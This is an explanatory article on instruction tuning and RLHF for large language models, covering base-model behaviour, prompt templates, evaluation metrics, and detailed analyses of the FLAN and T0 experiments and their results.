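# Instruction tuning of large language models, and the case for and against RLHF

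## What instruction tuning and RLHF are, and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with only this training is called a base model. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to train a base model further so that it follows requests. Instruction tuning trains the model on many tasks, each described in ordinary language and paired with correct answers. RLHF trains it to give answers that people prefer. Both came into use on large general-purpose models in 2021 and 2022, and developers now typically apply instruction tuning first, then some form of preference training.

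### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 (OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters) might well write similar requests about climate change or the big bang.

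*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two real examples of GPT-3 failing to do what a prompt asked. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts. Asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, without choosing one. The OpenAI team selected the prompts as illustrations but did not select among the outputs, and GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. GPT-3 therefore often has the ability, and careful prompting can bring it out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning as a way to unlock what GPT-3 could already do, since the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

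A base model can also give a wrong answer while predicting text well. In *Position*, a paper on testing base models for reasoning, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out that good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes. A model that has learned from them may continue "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. They found such passages in an open pretraining corpus. If they are right, part of any gain from instruction tuning may come from the model attempting the question rather than becoming better at it.

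The distinction between base and tuned models was never entirely clear, and it is much less clear now. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, note that web pages listing trivia questions with their answers already amount to training data for question answering. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining after pretraining, and its data often include text in instruction format, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models do this. For coding models, the stage can use hundreds of billions of tokens, as *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes. The experiments in *FineInstructions* (2026) pretrain models of 1.8 billion parameters directly on instruction-and-answer pairs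 made from ordinary documents. The "base models" in 2021 and 2026 experiments are therefore rather different starting points.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and instruction tuning

The older way to make a pretrained model do a particular task is to fine-tune it on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked with their sentiment. This works well, but it needs labelled data and a separate model for every task. Prompting specifies the task in the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A prompt can include a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

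Multi-task training fine-tunes one model on many tasks together. Researchers did this long before large language models, often to improve scores on those same tasks, and the shared format could be very simple. One earlier project put 20 question-answering datasets into a single fixed layout. Sanh and colleagues observe that models trained this way typically do not generalise to tasks that the layout cannot express.

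Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each described in plain language, in the hope that it learns to follow descriptions it was not trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) named the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* and called their model FLAN. Instruction tuning is a kind of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on inputs paired with the answers the model should give. SFT can be done without academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, began with answers that hired contractors wrote to requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers.

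Below, "few-shot" means that the examples are given in the prompt and the model's parameters don't change, as in the work on GPT-3 and FLAN. Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) use the term differently in *CrossFit*, where they fine-tune the model on the few examples (16 per class for classification tasks), which changes its parameters.

### One item in four formats

Instruction tuning mostly reuses existing datasets, turning each row into a request with a prompt template, a fixed wording with slots for the data. For example, one item in COPA, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions, has the premise "The terrorist set off the bomb" and two candidate effects, "The bomb exploded" and "The bomb was deactivated". *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows how four collections present this item: FLAN; CrossFit; PromptSource, a public pool of templates that Sanh and colleagues drew on; and *Super-NaturalInstructions*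 (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a set of 1,616 tasks.

| Collection | Template (slots in braces) | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect and a reply of "1" or "2"; then Input: {premise} (1) {first} (2) {second} | 1 |
| PromptSource | Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative. {premise} so – {first} – {second} | The bomb exploded. |
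| FLAN | {premise} What is the effect? OPTIONS: – {first} – {second} | The bomb exploded. |
| CrossFit | {premise} (A) {first} (B) {second} | The bomb exploded. |

With its slot filled, the FLAN version begins "The terrorist set off the bomb. What is the effect?" and then lists the options. The PromptSource version only implies an effect, with the word "so", and the Super-NaturalInstructions version doesn't specify whether the answer should be a cause or an effect. CrossFit has no instruction, so Iyer and colleagues had to write one for each of its tasks. The expected outputs also differ, so "The bomb exploded." breaks the instructions in the first row but is correct in the other three.

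Such choices can change a score a lot. On HellaSwag, a dataset for testing whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, the median accuracy of Sanh and colleagues' model rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when they removed the instructions from the prompts.

### The supervised loss, and what RLHF changes

Whatever the template, training works the same way. Let $s$ be the instruction and input together, and let $t_1, t_2, \dots$ be the tokens of the reference answer. The loss on one example is

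$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log p(t_j \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),$$

and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the sum of this over all examples. Take an answer of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, each given the tokens before it. Their product, 0.1, is the probability of the whole answer. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. Most of that comes from the third token, and raising its probability to 0.5 would bring the loss down to 1.61.

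Pretraining uses the same formula over every token in a document. Instruction tuning usually sums over the answer tokens only, so the model is given the request but is not trained to produce it. Chan and colleagues add that present-day instruction data wrap each request and answer in special markers that ordinary text does not contain. The text after the answer marker is always a successful answer, so the marker becomes a strong cue to produce one.

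The loss also depends on one reference answer. This matters little for a sentiment label but a lot for a story about a frog, because a different story that readers like just as much still counts as improbable text. RLHF uses human judgements instead of a reference answer. People compare answers the model has produced, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it for summarising text, before Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a broad range of requests.

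### Accuracy, overlap, spread and preference

Most of the early studies score multiple-choice items by rank classification. The evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to each candidate answer and takes the most probable as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of items where that choice is right. This method tends to score long answers lower than short ones, because a long answer's probability is the product of more terms, and Sanh and colleagues do not correct for length. Wei and colleagues point out that if there are many ways to say "yes", the probability spreads over them and the word "yes" itself looks unlikely. They address this with the list of options shown in the FLAN row of the table.

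The larger problem, to my mind's eye of any user, is that under ranking the model never has to write anything.

A base model that would have replied to the COPA item with three more exam questions can still score well. Wang and colleagues instead let the model generate its answer freely, which they consider a more realistic test.

Free-form answers need a different measure. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference. Rouge-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and combines that sequence's share of each text into one score. If the reference is "The bomb exploded", the answer "The bomb went off" shares two words with it. Those words are half of the answer and two-thirds of the reference, which gives a score of 0.57. The wrong answer "The bomb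 was deactivated" also scores 0.57.

Such accidents seem to average out over many items. Wang and colleagues compared Rouge-L with human ratings for several models and found a correlation of 0.998. That correlation is between average scores for whole models, so it is weak evidence about any single answer. They also warn that on tasks such as correcting grammar, a model can score well by copying its input. Low scores need to be compared with a baseline, because on their English test tasks, repeating the output of a random worked example scores 28.5 out of 100, close to the 30.2 scored by an 11-billion-parameter base model.

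Averaging scores across tasks is problematic because a point of accuracy isn't comparable to a point of Rouge-L. Ye and colleagues average relative gains instead. For example, a rise from 50% to 70% on one task (+40%) and a fall from 40% to 30% on another (−25%) give an average gain of 7.5%. Iyer and colleagues average accuracy with Rouge-L in some of their results, for ease of presentation.

Researchers measure robustness to wording by running the same test with several prompt templates. Sanh and colleagues report the median score and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores. Wei and colleagues report the mean over templates and, separately, the score of the template that did best on a development set, which tends to be higher. A narrow spread can also mean that a model scores poorly with nearly every template. When Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 with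 ten prompts on judging whether one sentence follows from another, nine gave accuracy close to guessing, and the interquartile range was only 1.28 points.

None of these measures suits a request for a story or career advice, so such answers are usually measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. To interpret a win rate, readers need to know the opposing model, the prompts and the judges. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used their own 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the opponent. They suspected that prompts written for their tuned models put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also tested on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Their judges were contractors who had to guess what the customer wanted, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. A win rate also doesn't show whether an answer won because it was correct or because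 it was pleasant to read.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

The main claim for instruction tuning is that it helps on unseen tasks, a term researchers use in at least three ways. The weakest test uses new examples of a trained task, such as new film reviews from a dataset already in the training mix. A harder test uses a new dataset from a trained category, such as a sentiment dataset when the model has trained on other sentiment datasets. The hardest withholds the whole category, so the model is tested on sentiment analysis without having trained on any sentiment dataset. Iyer and colleagues measure all three separately. Wei and colleagues count only the last as unseen, and train a separate model for each category they withhold.

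Even the strict version depends on how researchers define the categories. Wei and colleagues class COPA as commonsense reasoning, while Sanh and colleagues class it as sentence completion, so the two teams withhold different related datasets from training when they test on it. Sanh and colleagues call the categories "fuzzy", and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are somewhat subjective. Wei and colleagues also drop paraphrase datasets from training when they test inference between sentences, because the two are so alike. The meaning of "task" varies too. Iyer and colleagues use it for a dataset, and Sanh and colleagues for a general ability that a group of datasets tests, so an "unseen task" in the first sense can be a much easier test than in the second.

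Data can leak across any of these splits. To check the fine-tuning data, Iyer and colleagues searched for runs of 13 tokens shared by training and test examples, and inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs of tasks where more than 1% of the test examples overlapped. Test items may also have appeared in the web text used for pretraining. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found no evidence that it substantially affected their results. Outsiders cannot check for leaks when the training data is unpublished, a limitation Wang and colleagues note in their own comparison with InstructGPT, the model of Ouyang and colleagues.

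He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, object to defining "unseen" by task or category. They argue that tasks and categories are human conventions, and that training on individual examples similar to a test example helps a model with it, whatever their labels. When they reordered the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model, its loss on supposedly unseen tasks dropped suddenly once it reached examples close to the test set. They conclude that such generalisation is not truly "zero-shot". Their evidence concerns loss more than correct answers, and withholding a category still removes many of the closest examples, so the strict test keeps much of its value. But their argument implies that how unseen a task is depends on its distance from the training data, and a category label is only a rough measure of that distance.

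## FLAN and task types left out of training

FLAN, the Google model for which the term "instruction tuning" was coined, was the first large-scale test of the method on unseen tasks in the strict sense, which requires withholding the whole task category from training. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN* that training on one question-answering dataset might help a model with another, which would inflate the scores. The base model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters. Google pretrained it on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 90% of them English.

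### How the training data were mixed

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 public datasets into twelve categories, called clusters, and wrote ten templates for each dataset by hand. Most templates describe the original task, but up to three per dataset reverse it, so a dataset of film reviews also produces requests to write a review. Each training example gets one template at random.

"FLAN" in the results refers to several models trained with the same recipe, because each withheld category needs its own model. The model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was trained on translation, summarisation, sentiment and other tasks, but on no inference dataset. Instruction tuning took about 60 hours per model on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. It ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or roughly 250 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the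 pretraining text.

The datasets differ enormously in size. One part of ANLI, an inference dataset, has about 100,000 training examples, while CB, another inference dataset, has 250. If the team had sampled in proportion to size, the model would hardly ever have seen the small ones. They therefore kept at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, and counted at most 3,000 of those when setting how often to sample from it (the "mixing rate maximum"). If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples after the first limit, the probability of drawing the next example from it is

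$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}.$$

For example, a dataset of 30,000 examples has a weight of 3,000 and a dataset of 1,500 has a weight of 1,500, so training samples from them in a ratio of 2 to 1, where proportional sampling would give 20 to 1. The drawback is that each example from the small dataset comes up ten times as often as one from the large dataset.

The exact cap probably doesn't matter much. Iyer and colleagues later tested nine caps on a 30-billion-parameter model, from 128 up to a million, which is effectively no cap. Every capped mixture beat the uncapped one on average, but caps up to 4,096 all gave similar results.

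### Gains over the untuned model

FLAN and LaMDA-PT share all their pretraining, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the datasets on which Iyer and colleagues compared the two. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates, and the number of worked examples in the few-shot column varies by dataset.

| Dataset | Chance | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
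|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25.0 | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 25.0 | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 |
| CB (inference) | 33.3 | 42.9 | 34.4 | 64.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 54.7 | 43.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 50.0 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| ARC-easy (science questions) | 25.0 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 50.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
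| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 |

Across all 15 datasets in that comparison, the zero-shot average rises from 52.5 to 62.3. The gains are very uneven, and scores on BoolQ and Winogrande didn't improve.

The few-shot column helps show what kind of gain this is, most clearly for translation. From Romanian to English without examples, LaMDA-PT scored 9.7 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) and FLAN scored 36.8. But LaMDA-PT with five worked examples scored 37.5, so tuning helped about as much as putting a handful of examples in the prompt. LaMDA-PT could already translate, but without examples it mostly didn't. When Wei and colleagues asked it to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

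OpenBookQA looks different, since the base model, LaMDA-PT, scored far below FLAN even with worked examples. However, LaMDA-PT scored close to zero on most generation tasks when given FLAN's natural instructions, so Wei and colleagues tested it with the prompts OpenAI had designed for GPT-3. The two models therefore received different prompts, and FLAN's prompts list the candidate answers.

Results from Iyer and colleagues suggest that this matters a lot. They tuned OPT, Meta's 175-billion-parameter base model, and tested it on OpenBookQA with both prompt styles. With GPT-3's prompt, tuning barely changed the score (58.4 before and 58.2 after). With FLAN's templates, the score rose from 50.8 to 79.9. Neither the tuning nor the new format raised the score on its own. My best guess is that a tuned model can compare the listed options with one another, while an untuned one makes little use of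 the list.

The FLAN paper's headline result is that zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on ten. These counts use whichever template did best on a development set. They are also a poor measure of the effect of tuning, because LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model, already beat GPT-3 on some datasets. On RTE, for example, GPT-3 scored 63.5, LaMDA-PT 73.3 and FLAN 78.3, so about two-thirds of FLAN's lead came from the base model. Ouyang and colleagues later avoided this problem by tuning GPT-3 itself on FLAN's data. On most datasets, much smaller models trained on that dataset alone still beat FLAN by a wide margin. On MNLI, another inference dataset, such a model scored 92.2 and FLAN scored 51.1.

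### Why sentence completion did not improve

Wei and colleagues report one clear negative result. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks phrased as finishing a sentence or paragraph. Instruction tuning barely changed the score on COPA (90.0 to 90.6) and lowered it on HellaSwag (57.0 to 56.4). On ReCoRD, where the model completes a news passage, FLAN scored 67.8, while LaMDA-PT scored 87.6 with one worked example.

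The FLAN paper's explanation is that these tasks are the same as pretraining. A base model already continues text, so an instruction to continue it adds nothing. This is plausible but incomplete, because FLAN gained almost 13 points (79.5 to 92.2) on StoryCloze. The task in StoryCloze is to complete a short story with its last sentence, which is as close to pretraining as any of these tasks.

Iyer and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that the base model had better prompts. OpenAI had tuned the GPT-3 prompts for performance, whereas FLAN's score averages over good and bad templates. We can compare the two explanations using Iyer and colleagues' results with the 175-billion-parameter OPT, which they tested on the same datasets with a single GPT-3 prompt and with a varied pool of templates.

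| Dataset and prompts | OPT | OPT after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze, GPT-3 prompt | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| StoryCloze, average over varied templates | 57.0 | 95.0 |
| Winogrande, GPT-3 prompt | 73.7 | 73.0 |
| Winogrande, average over varied templates | 50.1 | 56.6 |

On StoryCloze the rival explanation looks right. The gain from tuning is either 38 points or nothing, depending on the prompts, and the tuned model with ordinary templates scores well above the base model with its engineered prompt. Winogrande fits the original explanation better. Tuning helps with the varied templates, but the tuned model still scores 17 points below the untuned model when the latter simply completes the sentence, so completion seems to be the better way to present that task.

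### More categories, more datasets, more templates

To see what drives the gains, Wei and colleagues held out three categories (inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning) and added the others to the training mixture one at a time, largest first. With summarisation alone, the model averaged 49.9% on the held-out categories. Adding translation raised the average to 55.0%, and reading comprehension raised it to 59.3%. Sentiment analysis left it almost unchanged at 59.2%. Three more categories, which brought the mixture to 39 datasets, raised it to 63.5%.

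The FLAN paper reports no sign of saturation in this curve. The later steps are smaller than the early ones, but the later categories also contain fewer datasets, so it is hard to tell whether returns were diminishing. The paper also tests only one order of adding the categories, and it acknowledges that the experiment can't show which training category helped which test category.

Each new category also added datasets, which confounds the effect of variety with that of quantity. A second experiment partly separates the two by keeping the number of training categories at seven. Using up to four datasets per category instead of one improved held-out performance by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one had very little effect, and none once there were four datasets per category. This surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten templates to keep the model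 from overfitting to one wording.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained models in a controlled setting to rewrite strings of symbols according to a stated rule. The models generalised to new rules once training covered enough different rules, even with very few examples of each. A new "instruction" in that experiment is a new task, not a new wording of an old one, so the finding agrees with both FLAN results. However, real tasks overlap in much messier ways than string rewrites do.

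### Model size, and the guess about capacity

Wei and colleagues also tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy over 13 held-out tasks. Tuning substantially helped the two largest models but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. Models of every size still improved by a large margin on the tasks they had trained on.

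Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 datasets may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. The small models' improvement on trained tasks is consistent with this. It is equally consistent with a small model learning 40 separate habits and applying the wrong one to a new task, which need not involve a lack of capacity. Tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on fewer datasets, to see whether the harm shrinks, would be one way to check. Wei and colleagues don't report such a test, and they present capacity only as a potential explanation.

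The harm does not seem to be general. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions and worked examples improved BART, a far smaller model, on unseen tasks. *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU* (2022) calls the findings contradictory, pointing to another project with consistent gains at 3 billion parameters and below. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that models from 77 million to 540 billion parameters can all benefit. *CLASS-IT* (2025) found that instruction tuning helped very small models trained on very little text somewhat if further fine-tuning followed, but less clearly in zero-shot tests. I think the 8 billion threshold is specific to LaMDA-PT and this training recipe.

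### Taking the instructions away

Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions matter or whether training on many tasks is enough without them. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the task and dataset name in front of each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs". The scores below are averages over four held-out categories: inference, reading comprehension, closed-book question answering and translation.

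| Fine-tuning prompts | Test prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 37.3 |

LaMDA-PT averages about 38 on the same datasets, although with GPT-3's prompts. So multi-task training without instructions appears to have gained nothing on new tasks, at least when the test uses instructions. That test is a bit unfair, because instructions first appear in the test. The version with names in both training and testing avoids this mismatch but still scores 8 points below FLAN. A name like "Translation: WMT'14 to French" is also a short instruction, which may be why training with names did so much better than training with neither names nor instructions.

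On inference, however, the version with names throughout scored higher than FLAN, 60.2 to 56.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the CB dataset, which has only 56 test examples.

FLAN's ability to follow instructions was still quite limited. It failed when asked for the second word of a sentence. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish. These failures are not very surprising, because nearly all its training instructions were single sentences describing well-known tasks.

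### Worked examples and learned prompts

FLAN also benefited from worked examples in the prompt, as many as fitted, up to 16. Its average score rose from 43.0 to 62.3 on SNLI and from 64.1 to 82.6 on CB. The choice of template also mattered less, and the standard deviation across templates on CB fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. But the average score on the hardest part of ANLI fell from 47.0 to 42.8.

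I think the paper's most convincing comparison is the one that replaces written prompts with prompt tuning, which puts a few trainable vectors (ten here) in front of the input and adjusts only those. Each model therefore gets a prompt optimised for it. Wei and colleagues did this for eight datasets, again with no related category in FLAN's training. With 32 training examples, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT by 83.0 to 52.4 on RTE and by 77.5 to 55.5 on BoolQ. With the full training sets, FLAN's lead narrowed, with scores of 91.7 to 82.0 on RTE and 86.3 to 82.8 on BoolQ.

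FLAN was ahead on all eight datasets in both settings, including COPA and ReCoRD, where instruction tuning had done little for zero-shot scores or seemed to hurt them. On ReCoRD with full training data, however, the lead was only 0.3 points. Tuning evidently improved the model in ways that the zero-shot scores on those datasets do not show.

### How unseen the test tasks were

Wei and colleagues note that sentiment analysis could count as a kind of reading comprehension. A more consequential overlap involves OpenBookQA, the dataset with the largest gain in the table above. They class it as reading comprehension and ARC as closed-book question answering, but both consist of four-option science questions. The published rules don't remove either category from training when the other is tested, so the model tested on each dataset had trained on the other. The gains are therefore closer to the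 "new dataset, familiar task" kind than the design suggests, though this does not make them spurious. The inference results are less exposed to this problem because the team also removed paraphrase datasets.

The templates that reverse a task make the categories overlap even more. For example, they can turn a question-answering dataset into practice in writing questions, which belongs to a different category. Iyer and colleagues removed such templates from their own collection for this reason.

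Some test examples may also have appeared in the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues searched for runs of words (about 13, depending on the dataset) that appeared in both, then scored FLAN on the "clean" examples, which had no match. Some datasets had almost no clean examples. The first part of ANLI had only 14 in 1,000, but nearly all the matches were in the background passages, which come from Wikipedia, and not in the statements to be judged. On OpenBookQA, 85% of examples were clean, and FLAN scored almost the same on them (74.8) as on the full set (74.6), so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its gain on that dataset.

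The contamination check is weaker for some other datasets. It used one template per dataset, and its overall score on ReCoRD was 4.6, compared with 67.8 in the main results. Comparing clean and contaminated examples at such a low score provides very little evidence about the effect of contamination. Matching runs of words also misses paraphrases. However, LaMDA-PT and FLAN were pretrained on the same text, so contamination could only widen the gap between them if tuning made memorised answers easier to elicit. This reasoning doesn't apply to the comparison with GPT-3, because GPT-3's pretraining data were different and only about a fifth the size.

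## T0 and the wording of prompts

While Google was developing FLAN, an open research project called BigScience was testing nearly the same method with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model less than a tenth of FLAN's size. BigScience was a year-long collaboration of about 600 researchers that began at the AI company Hugging Face.

Sanh and colleagues asked whether explicit training on many tasks produces zero-shot generalisation. A popular explanation of GPT-3's zero-shot ability was that web text implicitly contains many tasks, which a model learns while predicting the next word. If so, deliberate training might produce the same ability in a smaller model. They also asked whether training on more wordings of each task makes a model less sensitive to wording.

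### T5, a base model unused to prompts

T0 starts from T5, a Google model that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input and interprets each token using the tokens on both sides of it, and a decoder, which then writes the output. GPT-3 has only a decoder, which treats the request and answer as one stretch of text and interprets each token using only the tokens before it.

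T5 also differed from GPT-3 in its pretraining, because it learned to fill gaps in text rather than continue it. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gives the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". Training might replace "for inviting" and "last" with two different markers, and the model has to output each marker followed by the words it replaced. T5 had therefore never been trained on an input without markers, and every output it had learned to produce began with one.

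To make T5 behave more like GPT-3, Lester and colleagues trained it further to continue ordinary text. This took 100,000 steps, a tenth of the length of its original pretraining. BigScience started from this adapted version. It still responded poorly to prompts, doing far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size when Lester and colleagues gave it GPT-3's handwritten prompts.

The design seems to suit multi-task training, however. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained several kinds of model with similar amounts of compute and then tuned them on T0's training data. GPT-style decoders did best before tuning, but encoder-decoders pretrained to fill gaps did best afterwards, by a large margin on T0's test tasks. T0's results are therefore probably due in part to its architecture and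 pretraining, as well as its tuning.

### The Public Pool of Prompts

BigScience invited researchers to write prompts for existing datasets, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions in eight countries took part. The resulting Public Pool of Prompts held 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets when the T0 paper came out, an average of 11.7 per dataset. A "prompt" here is a pair of templates, one for the request and one for the answer. For an inference dataset, the request might be "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as possible answers.

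The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the prompt. The organisers also encouraged variety. In one prompt for spotting duplicate questions, the writer poses as a Quora administrator who can merge two posts only if they ask the same thing, and wants to know whether to merge them. *PromptSource* (2022), the paper on the software behind the collection, explains that contributors were to write five to ten or more prompts per dataset, partly so that researchers could test whether training on varied prompts makes models more robust. In early experiments, models tended to do better when prompts listed the possible answers, so the guidelines encouraged listing them in some prompts.

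Some prompts change the task, for instance by asking for a question that fits a given answer. Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on these prompts too, but left them out of the tests.

### Four held-out tasks and three training mixtures

Sanh and colleagues withheld four tasks from training:

- natural language inference
- coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to)
- sentence completion
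- word sense disambiguation (here, judging whether a word means the same in two sentences)

The T0 team trained a single model without any of the four held-out tasks, whereas the FLAN team trained a separate model for each type of task it held out. The T0 team chose natural language inference as one of the four because most people can do it without being taught.

The boundaries between tasks are debatable, as they were for FLAN. Sanh and colleagues kept paraphrase datasets in training, though the FLAN team had removed them when testing inference. They argue that in a paraphrase each sentence must follow from the other, while inference only requires one to follow from the other. One of them checked two inference datasets by hand and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. But they withheld sentence completion from training, partly because it might be too similar to inference.

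T0 was trained on 39 datasets. T0+ added ten that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, and T0++ added six more from SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, for a total of 55. The additions include sentence completion, coreference and word sense datasets, so of the four tasks withheld from T0, only natural language inference was also withheld from T0++.

### Accuracy

The table gives the median accuracy on each dataset, in percent, over all its test prompts. The last column is T0, and the two before it are versions trained with fewer prompts per dataset.

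| Test dataset | Adapted T5 | 1 prompt per dataset | 5.7 prompts (average) | 8.03 prompts (T0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, part 1 (inference) | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, part 2 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, part 3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| CB (inference) | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| RTE (inference) | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| WSC (coreference) | 57.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
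| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| COPA (completion) | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| Average of the medians | 43.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 |

Adapted T5 scores close to chance on nearly all of these, and T0 beats it on all 11. The answer to the first question is therefore yes, although the gain ranges from 6 points on HellaSwag to 46 on StoryCloze.

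T0 also matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on nine of the 11 datasets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a zero-shot GPT-3 score of 83.2 on StoryCloze, one of the nine. The two exceptions are Winogrande, where GPT-3 scored 70.2, and HellaSwag, where it scored 78.9. Removing the instructions from the prompts made little difference to T0 on Winogrande. It helped on HellaSwag, but T0 was still 21 points behind GPT-3. T0+, which had trained on HellaSwag, scored 85.8 on it.

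The count of nine also depends on which datasets are in the comparison. Sanh and colleagues left out LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word of a passage, which the GPT-3 paper groups with sentence completion. Including it would have given GPT-3 a third win. T0 scored 18.7% on it in its original form and 40.5% with GPT-3's prompt and version of the data, while a GPT-3 model of similar size scored 72.5%. Sanh and colleagues left it out because it has no answer options to choose from and because OpenAI's researchers estimated that 57% of its test examples were in GPT-3's training data.

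T0 was also tested on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks contributed by many researchers. On 13 of them, at least one of T0, T0+ and T0++ beat all the baselines, which were decoder-only language models trained by Google. Picking the best of three models makes that result easier to achieve. The comparison with adapted T5 is cleaner, and T0 beat it on all 14 tasks, though sometimes by very little. T0 scored 55.4 against 31.0 on logical deduction, but only 52.5 against 51.6 on a test of common misconceptions.

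### The median and the best prompt

The comparison with GPT-3 uses T0's median prompt but a single GPT-3 prompt that OpenAI's researchers had tuned by hand. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-3's prompts tend to do about as well as T0's best prompt on the same task, and better than its average prompt. The difference was largest for GPT-style models without multi-task tuning. In this respect the comparison favours GPT-3, which makes T0's nine wins more impressive.

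Reporting the best prompt's score overstates what a user would get, because finding that prompt takes labelled examples of a task that is supposed to be new. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) gave nine models of the GPT family five worked examples of each of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. Prompts chosen using only the five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. A user with no labelled examples has even less to go on, so the median score across prompts is a more realistic estimate of what that user will see.

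Sanh and colleagues cite this work as their reason for not selecting prompts. For the same reason, they used only the training tasks to decide which saved version of the model to test.

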